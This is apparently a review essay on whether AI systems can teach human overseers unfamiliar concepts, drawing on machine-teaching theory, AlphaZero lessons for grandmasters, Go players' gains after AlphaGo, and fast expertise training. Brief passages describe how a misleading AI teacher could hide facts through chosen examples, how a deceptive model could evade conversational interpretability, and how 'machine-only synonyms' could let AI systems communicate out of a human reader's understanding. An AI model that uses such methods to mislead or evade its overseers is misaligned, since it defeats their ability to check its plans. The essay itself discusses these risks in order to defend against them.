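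Getting honest answers from an AI is difficult even when people and the AI share the same concepts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) assumes that the developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables, which removes the ontology mismatch. It proves that if a training method doesn't favor any of several equally capable AIs, it can't be guaranteed to produce an honest one, even if people evaluate every answer correctly during training. Such a method could still work most of the time. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a more practical approach, training a model under evaluators of varying quality and then asking it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were checking its work. If this worked, overseers would have less to learn, but they would still need a way to tell that it had worked.

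## How should a teacher choose the examples it shows?

Even when a person can learn a concept, an AI teaching it has to choose which examples to show. Machine teaching is the mathematical study of this choice. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, describes it as the inverse of machine learning. A learner starts with examples and looks for the concept behind them, while a teacher already knows the concept and how the learner learns, and looks for the smallest set of examples that will lead the learner to the concept.

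A teacher who knows a concept may still need to show examples, because stating the concept may not be enough. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a geologist who knows how to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. The geologist can't put that knowledge into a student's head, so they pick informative rocks to show. An AI whose concept has no name yet is in a similar position.

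### Two examples instead of a hundred

Suppose a drug starts to work at some dose between 0 and 100 mg, and a learner wants to find that dose to within 1 mg. As a share of the whole range, the allowed error ε is 0.01. The number of examples the learner needs depends on who chooses them:

- If the doses come at random, the learner knows only that the threshold lies between the highest dose that failed and the lowest that worked. With n random doses the typical gap is about 1/n of the range, so the learner needs on the order of 1/ε, or 100 examples.
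- If the learner chooses the doses, they can ask about 50 mg, then 25 or 75, and halve the remaining range each time. This takes about log₂(1/ε) questions. Here that is 6.6, so seven are enough.
- If a teacher knows that the threshold is 37 mg, they can show that 36.5 mg fails and 37.5 mg works. The learner needs only these two examples.

To find the threshold to within 0.01 mg, the learner would need about 10,000 random examples or 14 questions, but still only two examples from the teacher.

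Zhu and colleagues write the teacher's task as one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over D: ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + η|D|

where θ̂ = the θ that minimises Σ loss(x, y, θ) + λ‖θ‖², summed over all (x, y) in D

In the second line, the learner uses the teaching set D to choose the concept θ̂ that best fits the examples, with a preference of strength λ for small values. In the first line, the teacher tries to bring θ̂ close to the true concept θ* while using few examples, each of which adds a penalty of η. For a human learner, the penalty could measure mental effort instead of the number of examples. The teacher can't solve the first line without knowing the second, and this causes most of the difficulty with human learners.

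### Teaching dimension

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1995) uses the teaching dimension to measure how hard a class of concepts is to teach. The teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples that is always enough to single out one concept from the others in the class. If the drug's threshold must be a whole number of milligrams, the teaching dimension is two, because the highest dose that fails and the lowest that works leave only one possible threshold.

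Rules that require several features at once also take few examples to teach. Suppose a well is safe only if it is deep, lined and uphill of every cesspool, and inspectors record 20 yes-or-no features of each well. If r is the number of features that matter and n is the total, the teaching dimension is min(r + 2, n + 1), which is five here. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* credits this result to Goldman and Kearns. The teacher first shows two safe wells that differ in all 17 of the other features, so none of those can matter. The teacher then shows three unsafe wells, each like a safe one except that it lacks a different one of the three required features. Those five examples identify the rule, although 20 features allow about a million different wells.

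Other concepts take far more examples. Suppose at most one of 1,000 pipes leaks. A teacher can teach which pipe leaks with one example, but has to show all 1,000 to teach that none leaks, because any pipe left out might be the leaky one. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) proved that the teaching dimension can grow exponentially even for fairly short rules that combine features using only "and" and "or".

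### Human learners forget

The two doses on either side of the threshold are ideal for a learner who remembers everything. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014) tested whether examples like these also work for people. They asked 600 people online to sort horizontal lines into two categories by length. Each person practised on 20 lines with feedback and then sorted 60 lines without it. The categories overlapped, so even the best possible rule was wrong 21.6% of the time.

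The teaching program used a model in which people compare each new line with examples they remember. With an excellent memory, the modelled learner did equally well whether practice lines were clumped just either side of the boundary, clumped far from it or spread out evenly. With a limited memory, it easily confused close examples, and the model predicted error rates of 24.5% after practice on the far clumps, 33.2% after random lines and 39.7% after the near clumps.

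People behaved more like the model with limited memory. Those who practised on the near clumps did worse than those who practised on random lines, and those who practised on the far clumps or the even spread did best. Poor eyesight doesn't explain the near-clump group's results, since 97% of participants could tell which of the two closest practice lines was longer. Those results are more striking because the random-line group was at a slight disadvantage. Its feedback reflected the overlap between the categories, while the designed sets always gave the same answer on each side of the boundary.

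The order of the examples matters too. In *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) modelled a learner who keeps a rule until an example contradicts it, then switches to another, usually one that fits the earlier examples better. Finding the smallest teaching set for this learner is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their program therefore adds whichever example helps most, one at a time. It started with easy examples and moved on to harder ones, though it was not programmed to do so. Another program, designed for a perfect learner, started with hard ones.

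They tested the program with 1,600 online workers, who learned to recognise butterflies, an endangered woodpecker or invented insects. In all three tasks, workers taught by the program did significantly better than untaught workers. They also did better than workers taught by the rival program, though the difference was significant only for the insects and woodpeckers. Their advantage over workers shown random examples was less certain, with p-values of 0.05 for the insects and 0.07 for the woodpeckers.

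### Showing people where to look

A learner who sees only an image and its label has to guess which part of the image matters. Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, added highlights that showed which parts a neural network had used to classify each image. Learners saw 20 images with feedback and then classified 20 new ones, with about 40 people in each condition. Their average accuracy was:

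| | Random images | Random images with highlights | Chosen images | Chosen images with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five butterfly species | 65% | 67% | 65% | 68% |
| Three eye conditions | 51% | 63% | 65% | 72% |
| Three Chinese characters | 47% | 59% | 52% | 46% |

The result on eye scans is the most encouraging one for teaching an unfamiliar concept. After 20 examples, people with no apparent training were 72% accurate at sorting images that doctors use to diagnose disease, compared with 33% for guessing.

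When teaching Chinese characters, the program used a neural network's features to judge which images were similar. The fourth image it chose showed the same character as the third, but looked so different that most learners got it wrong. Mac Aodha and colleagues then asked 51 people to group the characters by appearance and rebuilt the similarity measure from their answers. They also rated the clarity of the highlights by hand. With both changes, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. The ratings may have helped more than the new similarity measure, which raised accuracy only from 52% to 53% when used without highlights.

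### Learners who know that someone is teaching them

The learners in these models treat examples as if they had turned up by chance. People draw stronger conclusions when they believe that a teacher chose the examples to help them. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two linked equations, where h is a concept and d is a set of examples:

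P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

The teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right concept, and the parameter α sets how strong this preference is. The learner asks which concept would have led a helpful teacher to choose these examples.

For example, suppose a resident thinks it equally likely that only pump A is contaminated or that pumps A and B both are. A health officer names one contaminated pump, A. If the officer picked a contaminated pump at random, the resident should think it 67% likely that only A is contaminated. But an officer who wanted to teach that both were contaminated would do better to name B, since that rules out "only A". With α set to 1, this officer would name B three times out of four. A resident who knows this should raise their estimate that only A is contaminated to 80%. If the officer takes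 this reasoning into account when choosing a pump, and the resident allows for that, the estimate rises to 86%. Repeating the process raises it to 89%, and eventually it approaches certainty.

Shafto and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. They showed 84 people three lines from a category and asked how likely other lines were to belong to it. Some people saw lines that earlier participants had picked for teaching, and others saw random ones. Separately, the researchers told some people that a teacher had chosen the lines and others that the lines were random. People who believed a teacher had chosen the lines generalised less broadly from them, whichever kind they had seen.

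Trust therefore makes teaching faster, but it also makes the learner easier to mislead. In the 1,000-pipe example, a trusting learner needs no examples to conclude that nothing leaks, because a helpful teacher would have shown them any leak. A dishonest teacher could hide a leak by saying nothing. Even an honest teacher can mislead a learner who expects them to choose examples differently. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out that this mismatch can remove the benefit of knowing about the teacher.

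The equations also leave out some of what people expect from a teacher. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 151 people make ten-bead necklaces to teach three short patterns of beads. A program based on Shafto and colleagues' equations also made necklaces, and a second program picked necklaces at random from all those that contained the patterns. Another 295 people then saw one necklace at a time and tried to name its three patterns. They found the most patterns in the necklaces made by people, fewer in those based on the equations, and the fewest in those picked at random.

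One likely reason is that the human teachers tended to place the patterns one after another from the left, as if the learner would read them like a sentence. Adding this habit to the program's equations improved their predictions of the teachers' choices. Learners found about one pattern in three on average. A simulated learner that reasoned carefully from the same necklaces did only slightly better, because a single necklace was too ambiguous.

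Researchers still know fairly little about how people choose examples. A teacher might look for the most typical examples, for a set that represents the whole category, or for variety. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026), in which adults picked one to three images to teach a new visual category, notes that earlier work hadn't systematically compared these aims.

### Language models as teachers

Besides choosing examples, a language model can explain a concept in words. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether such explanations help people learn a strategy for finding faults. In one version, participants looked for the one clog in a network of pipes by choosing where to measure the water pressure. A program learned a good strategy in the form of logical rules, and a language model turned the rules into explanations. Some participants received these explanations, some received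 short ones written by experts, and others had to learn by themselves.

The language model's explanations didn't help people choose better measurements or transfer what they had learned. Language models have improved a lot since then, so this is weak evidence about what current ones can teach. Still, a person can read an explanation of a good strategy without learning to use it.

### Why small teaching sets are fragile

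Machine teaching is efficient because the teacher knows how the learner will respond, so a mistake about the learner can make the lesson fail. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the teacher wants the learner to learn the line y = x, which has a slope of 1. The learner pulls its estimates towards zero, and λ sets how strongly. After one example, it estimates the slope as xy / (x² + λ). If λ is 1, the teacher can compensate by showing the point x = 1, y = 2, which isn't on the line, and the learner's estimate is 2/2 = 1. But if λ is really 2, the same example gives a slope of 2/3.

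With 100 honest examples at x = 1, y = 1, a learner with λ = 1 would estimate 0.99 and a learner with λ = 2 would estimate 0.98. These examples work for both learners, but the single example works for only one.

Some mistakes about the learner do less harm. In simulations by Singla and colleagues, the teaching program didn't need an exact estimate of how consistently learners followed their rules, as long as it allowed for some inconsistency. Shafto and colleagues likewise advise teachers who are unsure about the learner not to insist on the examples that look best in theory.

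The problem is more serious if the learner can't represent the concept at all. Suppose the drug works only between 37 and 80 mg and is poisonous above that, but the learner assumes that a larger dose always works better. Examples at 36.5 and 37.5 mg will teach them the correct lower threshold, but they will then approve a dose of 90 mg. A hundred random doses would include about 20 above 80 mg, which would show the learner that their assumption was wrong, while the two chosen examples would not. Singla and colleagues avoided this problem by removing any teaching images that their best rule misclassified, which a teacher of real overseers couldn't safely do.

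Teach-then-approve is especially prone to this problem because its overseers lack the concept they need. The cholera-era council would learn little from comparing two equally clear wells, one safe and one infected, until somebody told the councillors to look at where the sewage went. The highlights in Mac Aodha and colleagues' experiment provided a simple version of this guidance by marking the features that mattered, although those features were already visible.

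Choosing examples is even harder when a panel of overseers must all see the same ones. Zhu and colleagues note that one set generally can't teach several different learners perfectly, even if the teacher understands each of them. The teacher can choose the set that is best for the average member or the one that is best for whoever would learn least. The second is safer if one confused member could change the panel's verdict.

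A teacher can reduce these risks by asking the learner to predict a new case after a few examples, then using the answer to correct its model of how the learner thinks. It can also test the lesson on another AI first, as researchers did when they selected chess concepts to teach to grandmasters, though an AI may not learn as a person does. The overseer can ask for random cases in addition to the chosen ones. At 20 seconds each, 100 random cases would take about half an hour, and they could expose a wrong assumption that the teacher had missed or wanted to hide. Someone other than the teacher would have to draw these cases and check the answers for this to work.

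## What have superhuman systems taught people so far?

The experiments on choosing examples taught people concepts that other people already had, such as how to tell butterfly species apart. The most direct test of whether an AI can teach people something nobody knew comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas missing from human chess, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

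### Finding a concept without knowing what it is

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task and contains nothing irrelevant. When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, z. They assume that the network stores each concept as another list of the same length, v. Multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results gives v · z, which measures how strongly the concept is present. The search misses any concept that the network stores in a more complicated way.

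To find v, they used the fact that AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. If an idea led it to prefer one line of play, that idea should be more strongly present there than in the lines it judged worse. So they solved this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ,ⱼ⁻ for every t ≤ T and j ≤ J

Here zₜ⁺ is the layer's activity t moves into the preferred line, which is T moves long. Similarly, zₜ,ⱼ⁻ is the activity at the same depth in a worse line that branches off at move j, and J is the latest branching point considered. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Making it small pushes most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant information. A working version also has to rule out v = 0, because that would satisfy every inequality.

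For example, suppose a layer produces only three numbers, (5, 2, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 2, 3) in a worse one. The vector (1, 0, 0) separates the two lines using only the first number, which is larger in the preferred line.

Some plans prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them could be arbitrary. They also focused on positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, to find ideas that it learned late in training.

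### Choosing concepts to teach

Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them for teachability and then for novelty.

The teachability filter tested whether a weaker network could learn each concept from examples. For each concept's vector, the researchers collected other positions in which the vector separated the preferred line from a worse one. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of these positions, trained it to imitate the final version on some of them, and tested it on the rest. For the concepts shown in the paper, this helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A small set of examples could raise the early version to a level that AlphaZero had reached only after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.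 The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The novelty filter compared each remaining concept with human games. Schut and colleagues extracted patterns of network activity from grandmasters' games (uʰ) and from AlphaZero's own games (uᵃ), then tried to rebuild the vector from k patterns of each kind. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

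A positive score means the patterns in AlphaZero's games reproduce the concept better than those in human games. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 vectors, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

A concept can pass the novelty filter even if some players already know the idea but rarely get to use it. The teachability filter causes a bigger problem for oversight, because an overseer can't choose which concept a plan depends on. Starting with the concepts that are easiest to teach makes sense, but a plan may depend on one of the 98% that Schut and colleagues discarded. Some of the discarded vectors weren't useful concepts, so the figure overstates how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught, but the study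 doesn't show by how much.

### Four grandmasters

The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), thanks the four players by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each of them studied three or four concepts, mostly different from the others', in three phases:

1. They solved four puzzles for each concept without help.
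2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. All four players improved:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/12 | 5/12 |
| 2 | 4/12 | 7/12 |
| 3 | 3/12 | 5/12 |
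| 4 | 6/16 | 7/15 |
| Total | 13/52 (25%) | 24/51 (47%) |

The fourth player's reported gain of 6 percentage points fits a final score of 7/16 better than 7/15, but this hardly changes the total. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is weaker, and White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn is still on h7, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of four new ones afterwards.

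Strong players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but AlphaZero's combination of the two surprised them. It breaks the usual rule against trading a valuable piece for less valuable ones. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. If so, experts may need to learn when to ignore a rule that usually works, much as the cholera-era council had to stop judging water by its clarity.

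### How much did the grandmasters learn?

The study had no human control group. Schut and colleagues compared the concept's own positions with random ones when they taught the weaker networks, but not when they taught people. A grandmaster who had seen AlphaZero's answers to unrelated puzzles might also have improved, by learning to consider stranger moves. They reply that top players routinely look for moves that aren't obvious, so this kind of priming should affect them less than it would weaker players, which is plausible but wasn't tested in the experiment.

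The new puzzles may also have been easier. The researchers assigned puzzles to the phases at random, which would even out their difficulty over hundreds of puzzles but does so much less reliably with four per concept. Four puzzles are also too few to confirm that a particular player learned a particular concept.

The size of the improvement is uncertain too. The first grandmaster accounts for five of the 11 extra correct answers, and without that player the scores rise from 33% to 49%. Scores changed on ten concepts. If the teaching had no effect and each of those scores was equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would rise about 5.5% of the time.

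Schut and colleagues report that grandmasters solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose in eight cases, stayed the same in three and fell in two, and with that average, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. The grandmasters probably did improve, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

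A controlled trial with players this strong would be difficult to run. If half of the 22-point gain came from priming, researchers would need about 310 test puzzles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the other half. With 12 puzzles per player, that means at least 26 elite grandmasters in each group.

The scores could also understate what the players learned. In the last phase, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose a different one, which counted as wrong. Schut and colleagues attribute this to overthinking and to the players being more familiar with existing strategies. People also have good reasons to avoid some of AlphaZero's moves, because a complicated position is riskier for someone who can't calculate as far ahead. An overseer only has to recognise a good plan, so they might do better than these scores suggest.

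### Go after AlphaGo

The board game Go provides evidence from far more people. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and comparable programs became publicly available the following year. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

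One study used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to measure the quality of each move. If KataGo's best move would give a player a 55% chance of winning and the player's actual move gave 52%, the move scored 100 − (55 − 52) = 97. Average move quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

Players also became more inventive. For each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence nobody had recorded before. After AlphaGo, these novel moves came earlier in the game than expected from the long-term trend, and they were better. On average, a novel move scored 0.61 points lower than other moves before 2016 and only 0.09 points lower afterwards, even though the other moves had improved by 0.60 points.

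The timing suggests that AI caused the improvement, but other things could have changed at the same time. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. This is useful evidence, though the soldiers presumably also had less time to practise.

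The review also reports that Choi and colleagues found little change in the quality of play until early 2017, when a free program came out. Quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and levelled off, and younger players gained more than older ones. So professionals may have learned less from AlphaGo's published games than from a program they could use to analyse any position.

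Even so, people remain far behind the best Go systems. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

### Understanding or memory?

Professionals could have improved by memorising the AI's moves. That would help them win games but wouldn't help an overseer judge an unfamiliar plan. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in five ways:

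- About 60% of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved too.
- Quality rose even between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games had left every recorded sequence by move 21.
- Quality rose in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would be less useful.
- Players became more inventive even if you count only novel moves that KataGo wouldn't have chosen.
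- The increase in novelty remained after the researchers added 600,000 AI moves to the historical record, so that moves copied from an AI would be less likely to count as new.

This is good evidence against the simplest kind of memorisation. But some players may have studied with other programs, whose choices don't always match KataGo's. A player can also memorise a sequence for one corner of the board and reuse it in games that differ everywhere else. Shin and colleagues claim only that memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

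Copying probably played some part. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points to a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program like AlphaGo Zero, and suggests that people may be copying the AI's solutions and passing them on.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for a deeper change in how professionals play. To measure how much different parts of the board depend on each other, they had KataGo predict who would end up controlling each area, added a stone at a random empty point, and recorded which predictions changed together. After repeating this many times, they linked the areas whose predictions tended to change together, with stronger links between nearby areas. Their measure of "strategic tension" is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links. It is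 high when one move can affect several unsettled areas at once.

Tension in professional Go games rose between 1980 and 2026, moving closer to the level in games between strong programs. General improvement doesn't easily explain the rise, because tension falls as skill increases among players ranked from beginner to expert. Simple habits, such as how far players move from the previous stone, don't easily explain it either. Professionals seem to have become more willing to leave several fights unresolved, which would be hard to learn by memorising moves.

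But the rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues connect it with earlier programs such as Crazy Stone, but no program had beaten a top professional by then, so something else may have started the trend. The researchers also found that professionals make more errors as fights accumulate in the middle of the game, while the error rate of a mixed group of programs stayed low. Players seem to have adopted a style that they can't yet handle as well as the programs can. An overseer could similarly become comfortable with an AI's way of planning before they can spot a bad plan.

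AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol was the 37th of the second game, which it estimated a human would play only one time in 10,000. In 2025, Hewitt and colleagues wrote that people had yet to understand the general concept behind the move.

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls games a rare example of AI discoveries changing how people solve problems, though AI proofs in mathematics may provide others. Games are also unusually easy to learn from. A professional player can try an idea against a program, see its reply within seconds, and keep practicing this way for years. Someone who has to approve a new power grid gets very little practice of this kind.

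### A tutor that keeps track of the learner

The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves alone. They couldn't try their own move and see how AlphaZero would answer it, and Schut and colleagues suggest adding this to improve the teaching. Kim and colleagues go further and propose that a language model should teach people through conversation, an approach they call agentic interpretability. The model tracks what the learner knows, offers help without being asked, and adapts its explanations during the conversation. The learner in turn gets better at predicting what the model will do.

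Most interpretability research examines a model without its help, for example by measuring its internal activity, but here the model helps to explain itself. It needs information about the learner so that it can choose what to explain instead of guessing or explaining everything.

Schut and colleagues pitched their lessons just beyond what the learner could do alone, an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who called this range the zone of proximal development. For someone who can add but not multiply, multiplication might lie inside the zone and calculus outside it. Schut and colleagues chose elite grandmasters partly because AlphaZero's concepts were more likely to lie within their zone, whereas a casual player could study the same puzzles and learn nothing.

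The zone moves as the learner improves, so an overseer could reach a distant concept through a series of lessons. The number of lessons depends on what the overseer already knows. A panel of engineers might need three lessons to understand a new kind of power grid, while a panel of ordinary citizens might need 300.

Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might identify that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then design puzzles to address that weakness while the player asks questions. They don't report a trial with people. They suggest testing such a tutor by checking whether the learner can predict how the model would classify new cases. If the model's answers aren't available, researchers could measure a practical outcome, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up.

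A fair test would be difficult because every learner has a different conversation with the model, and even small changes in wording can alter its replies. Kim and colleagues suggest using other language models as stand-ins for human learners while developing the method. This would be cheap, but the final test still has to involve people.

Their concession about deceptive models follows from the format, because a conversation covers only part of what a model does and could miss behaviour that an uncooperative model hides. They think methods that examine the model's internals directly may be better suited to high-stakes decisions.

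One of their ideas combines the two approaches by having researchers question a model while changing its internal activity, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with the activity the researchers could see. This might expose some lies, but a model can still leave out the most important fact without being inconsistent.

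### New words for a machine's concepts

A new concept is easier to discuss if it has a name. Hewitt and colleagues, who argued that people need new words to understand AI, developed a way to create them. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. They choose the embedding E that minimises the average of a loss L(x, y₁, y₂) over a set of examples. Each x is a request containing the new word, y₁ is a response that shows the concept, and y₂ is one that doesn't. The loss is lower when the model makes y₁ more likely relative to y₂. The rest of the model doesn't change, so it behaves as before when nobody uses the word.

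The researchers used this method to investigate what Gemma, one of Google's language models, rates as a good answer. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained a new word on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma gave them an average score of 3.8 out of 5. When they asked for the opposite, the average was 3.2. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. But the answers were still informative. A "good" tiramisu recipe used effusive language, while the opposite request produced a refusal.

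In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) then asked a newer version of Gemma to explain its new words. They trained words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. To check an explanation, they put it into the request in place of the new word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. The new words moved Gemma's behaviour, on average, 92% of the way from its usual answers to the training examples. Longer explanations, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, moved it 83% of the way. The best single-word synonyms moved it only 39% of the way.

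So a model can sometimes describe a concept it learned only from examples, which is encouraging for teaching. But some of the descriptions would mislead a person. One new word meant "answer in a single sentence", and Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response shortened from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened the median response of Gemini, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call words like this machine-only synonyms. Two AI systems could use them to communicate while a person reading the conversation misunderstood it.

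Longer explanations can mislead people too. The explanation of the word for wrong answers called for random words, misspellings and unfinished sentences. It scored 127%, meaning it made the model's answers even worse than the training examples. But someone who read it would expect gibberish and might miss a fluent answer that was false. The test measures whether an explanation has the right effect on a model, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the explanation teaches a person the right concept.

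People already understood nearly all the concepts in these experiments. The main exception was a new word for answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the request contained the word and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead. The researchers didn't test whether a person could learn what Gemma had learned about Gemini.

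## How fast can an adult acquire expert-level concepts?

The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero had spent most of their lives on chess before they saw its puzzles. An overseer may have only a month and know far less about the subject of the plan. How much they can learn in that time depends on whether they need to recognise the concept, apply it, or judge with it under pressure. Recognising a concept means telling whether a case is an example of it. Applying it means using it to solve a problem. Judging with it under pressure means reaching a sound verdict on an unusual case when time is short and some information is missing.

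A councillor in the cholera example might learn in an afternoon to spot wells near a cesspool on a map. Learning to work out where the sewage from a new row of houses will end up would take longer. Learning to rule on a well at a noisy public meeting, using a survey that leaves out half the drains, would take longer still.

The usual rule of thumb is that it takes ten years to become an expert. Hoffman and Feltovich (2010), in *Accelerated Proficiency and Facilitated Retention*, a review for the US Air Force, explain this partly by the complexity of expert work and partly by the rarity of difficult cases. The second reason suggests that people could learn faster by practising on a collection of difficult cases, one after another. A technician who sees a certain fault once a month will see 120 examples in ten years. At half an hour each, a trainee could work through all 120 in 60 hours.

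### Recognising a pattern

Some of the fastest results come from perceptual training, in which people sort hundreds of images and find out immediately whether each answer was right. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* (Chen, HolcDorf et al., 2017) taught about 140 people with no medical training to spot broken hips on X-rays. The learners completed between 200 and 1,280 practice trials, depending on the experiment. Nobody taught them any rules, but when they missed a fracture, the program showed them where it was.

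Chen and colleagues estimated that the best five learners in a group of about 25 would need 1,121 images, or 52 minutes at about 2.8 seconds per image, to match radiologists with an average of 8.5 years' experience. They chose the five using the first half of the final test and scored them on the second half, so luck in the first half couldn't inflate the result. But after 1,280 images, the average learner hadn't overtaken even first- and second-year trainee radiologists. The task was also just a yes-or-no question about one kind of injury. *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* points out that harder distinctions might take longer to learn.

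People who practised only on the more difficult X-rays saw more images than people who practised on a mixture, but did worse. So the shortcut of concentrating on difficult cases may not suit beginners. Hoffman and Feltovich recommend it mainly for intermediate and advanced learners.

*Mastering Electrocardiogram Interpretation Skills Through a Perceptual and Adaptive Learning Module* (Krasne, Stevens and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that taught medical students and trainee emergency doctors a harder task, sorting ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) into 15 categories. Even cardiologists find this difficult. *EYE-ECG* reports that a meta-analysis of 78 studies found an average accuracy of 75% for cardiologists and 42% for medical students. The program kept returning to each category until the learner had correctly identified three examples in a row, each within 15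 seconds. Finishing took an average of 46 minutes for the most senior trainees and 88 minutes for the least experienced students.

Their accuracy rose by between 0.9 and 3.2 standard deviations, depending on the group. A gain of one standard deviation would typically take an average learner past 84% of the group's original scores. The most senior trainees identified one dangerous type of heart attack within 15 seconds 64% of the time before the training and 93% of the time after it. These learners already had years of medical education, though, and the study had no randomly assigned control group. One of the researchers also founded a company that develops this kind of training.

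### Solving problems

The Digital Tutor provides some of the most striking evidence that people can learn to apply concepts quickly. DARPA, the US military's research agency, built this program to train Navy recruits as IT technicians. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) compared 12 recruits who had used it for 16 weeks with 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course and 12 experienced technicians whose commanders considered them especially capable. Teams of three spent two and a half days repairing faults in systems that ran the Navy's software.

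| | Digital Tutor, 16 weeks | Classroom course, 35 weeks | Experienced technicians, average 9.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults repaired | 104 of 140 attempted | 33 of 87 attempted | 52 of 100 attempted |
| Harmful changes left behind, per attempt | 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Average score on a written test, out of about 350 | 272 | 164 | 132 |
| Score on a security exercise | 44% | 45% | 69% |

In troubleshooting, the tutored teams scored 4.2 standard deviations above the experienced technicians and 8.0 above the classroom graduates. These figures are very imprecise because each group had only four teams, but chance is unlikely to explain the lead. The tutored teams averaged 132 points and the experienced teams 70, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40 to 85 points for the difference. Interviewers who didn't know which recruits had used the tutor also rated the tutored recruits above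 the classroom graduates, but by only 0.9 standard deviations.

A commenter on *DARPA Digital Tutor*, an online discussion of the results, worried that the program might have taught to the test. The test problems did at least come from real requests for help that ships had sent to experts ashore. But this may have put the experienced technicians at a disadvantage. Ships send these requests when their own technicians can't repair a fault, so the technicians may get little practice at repairing such faults.

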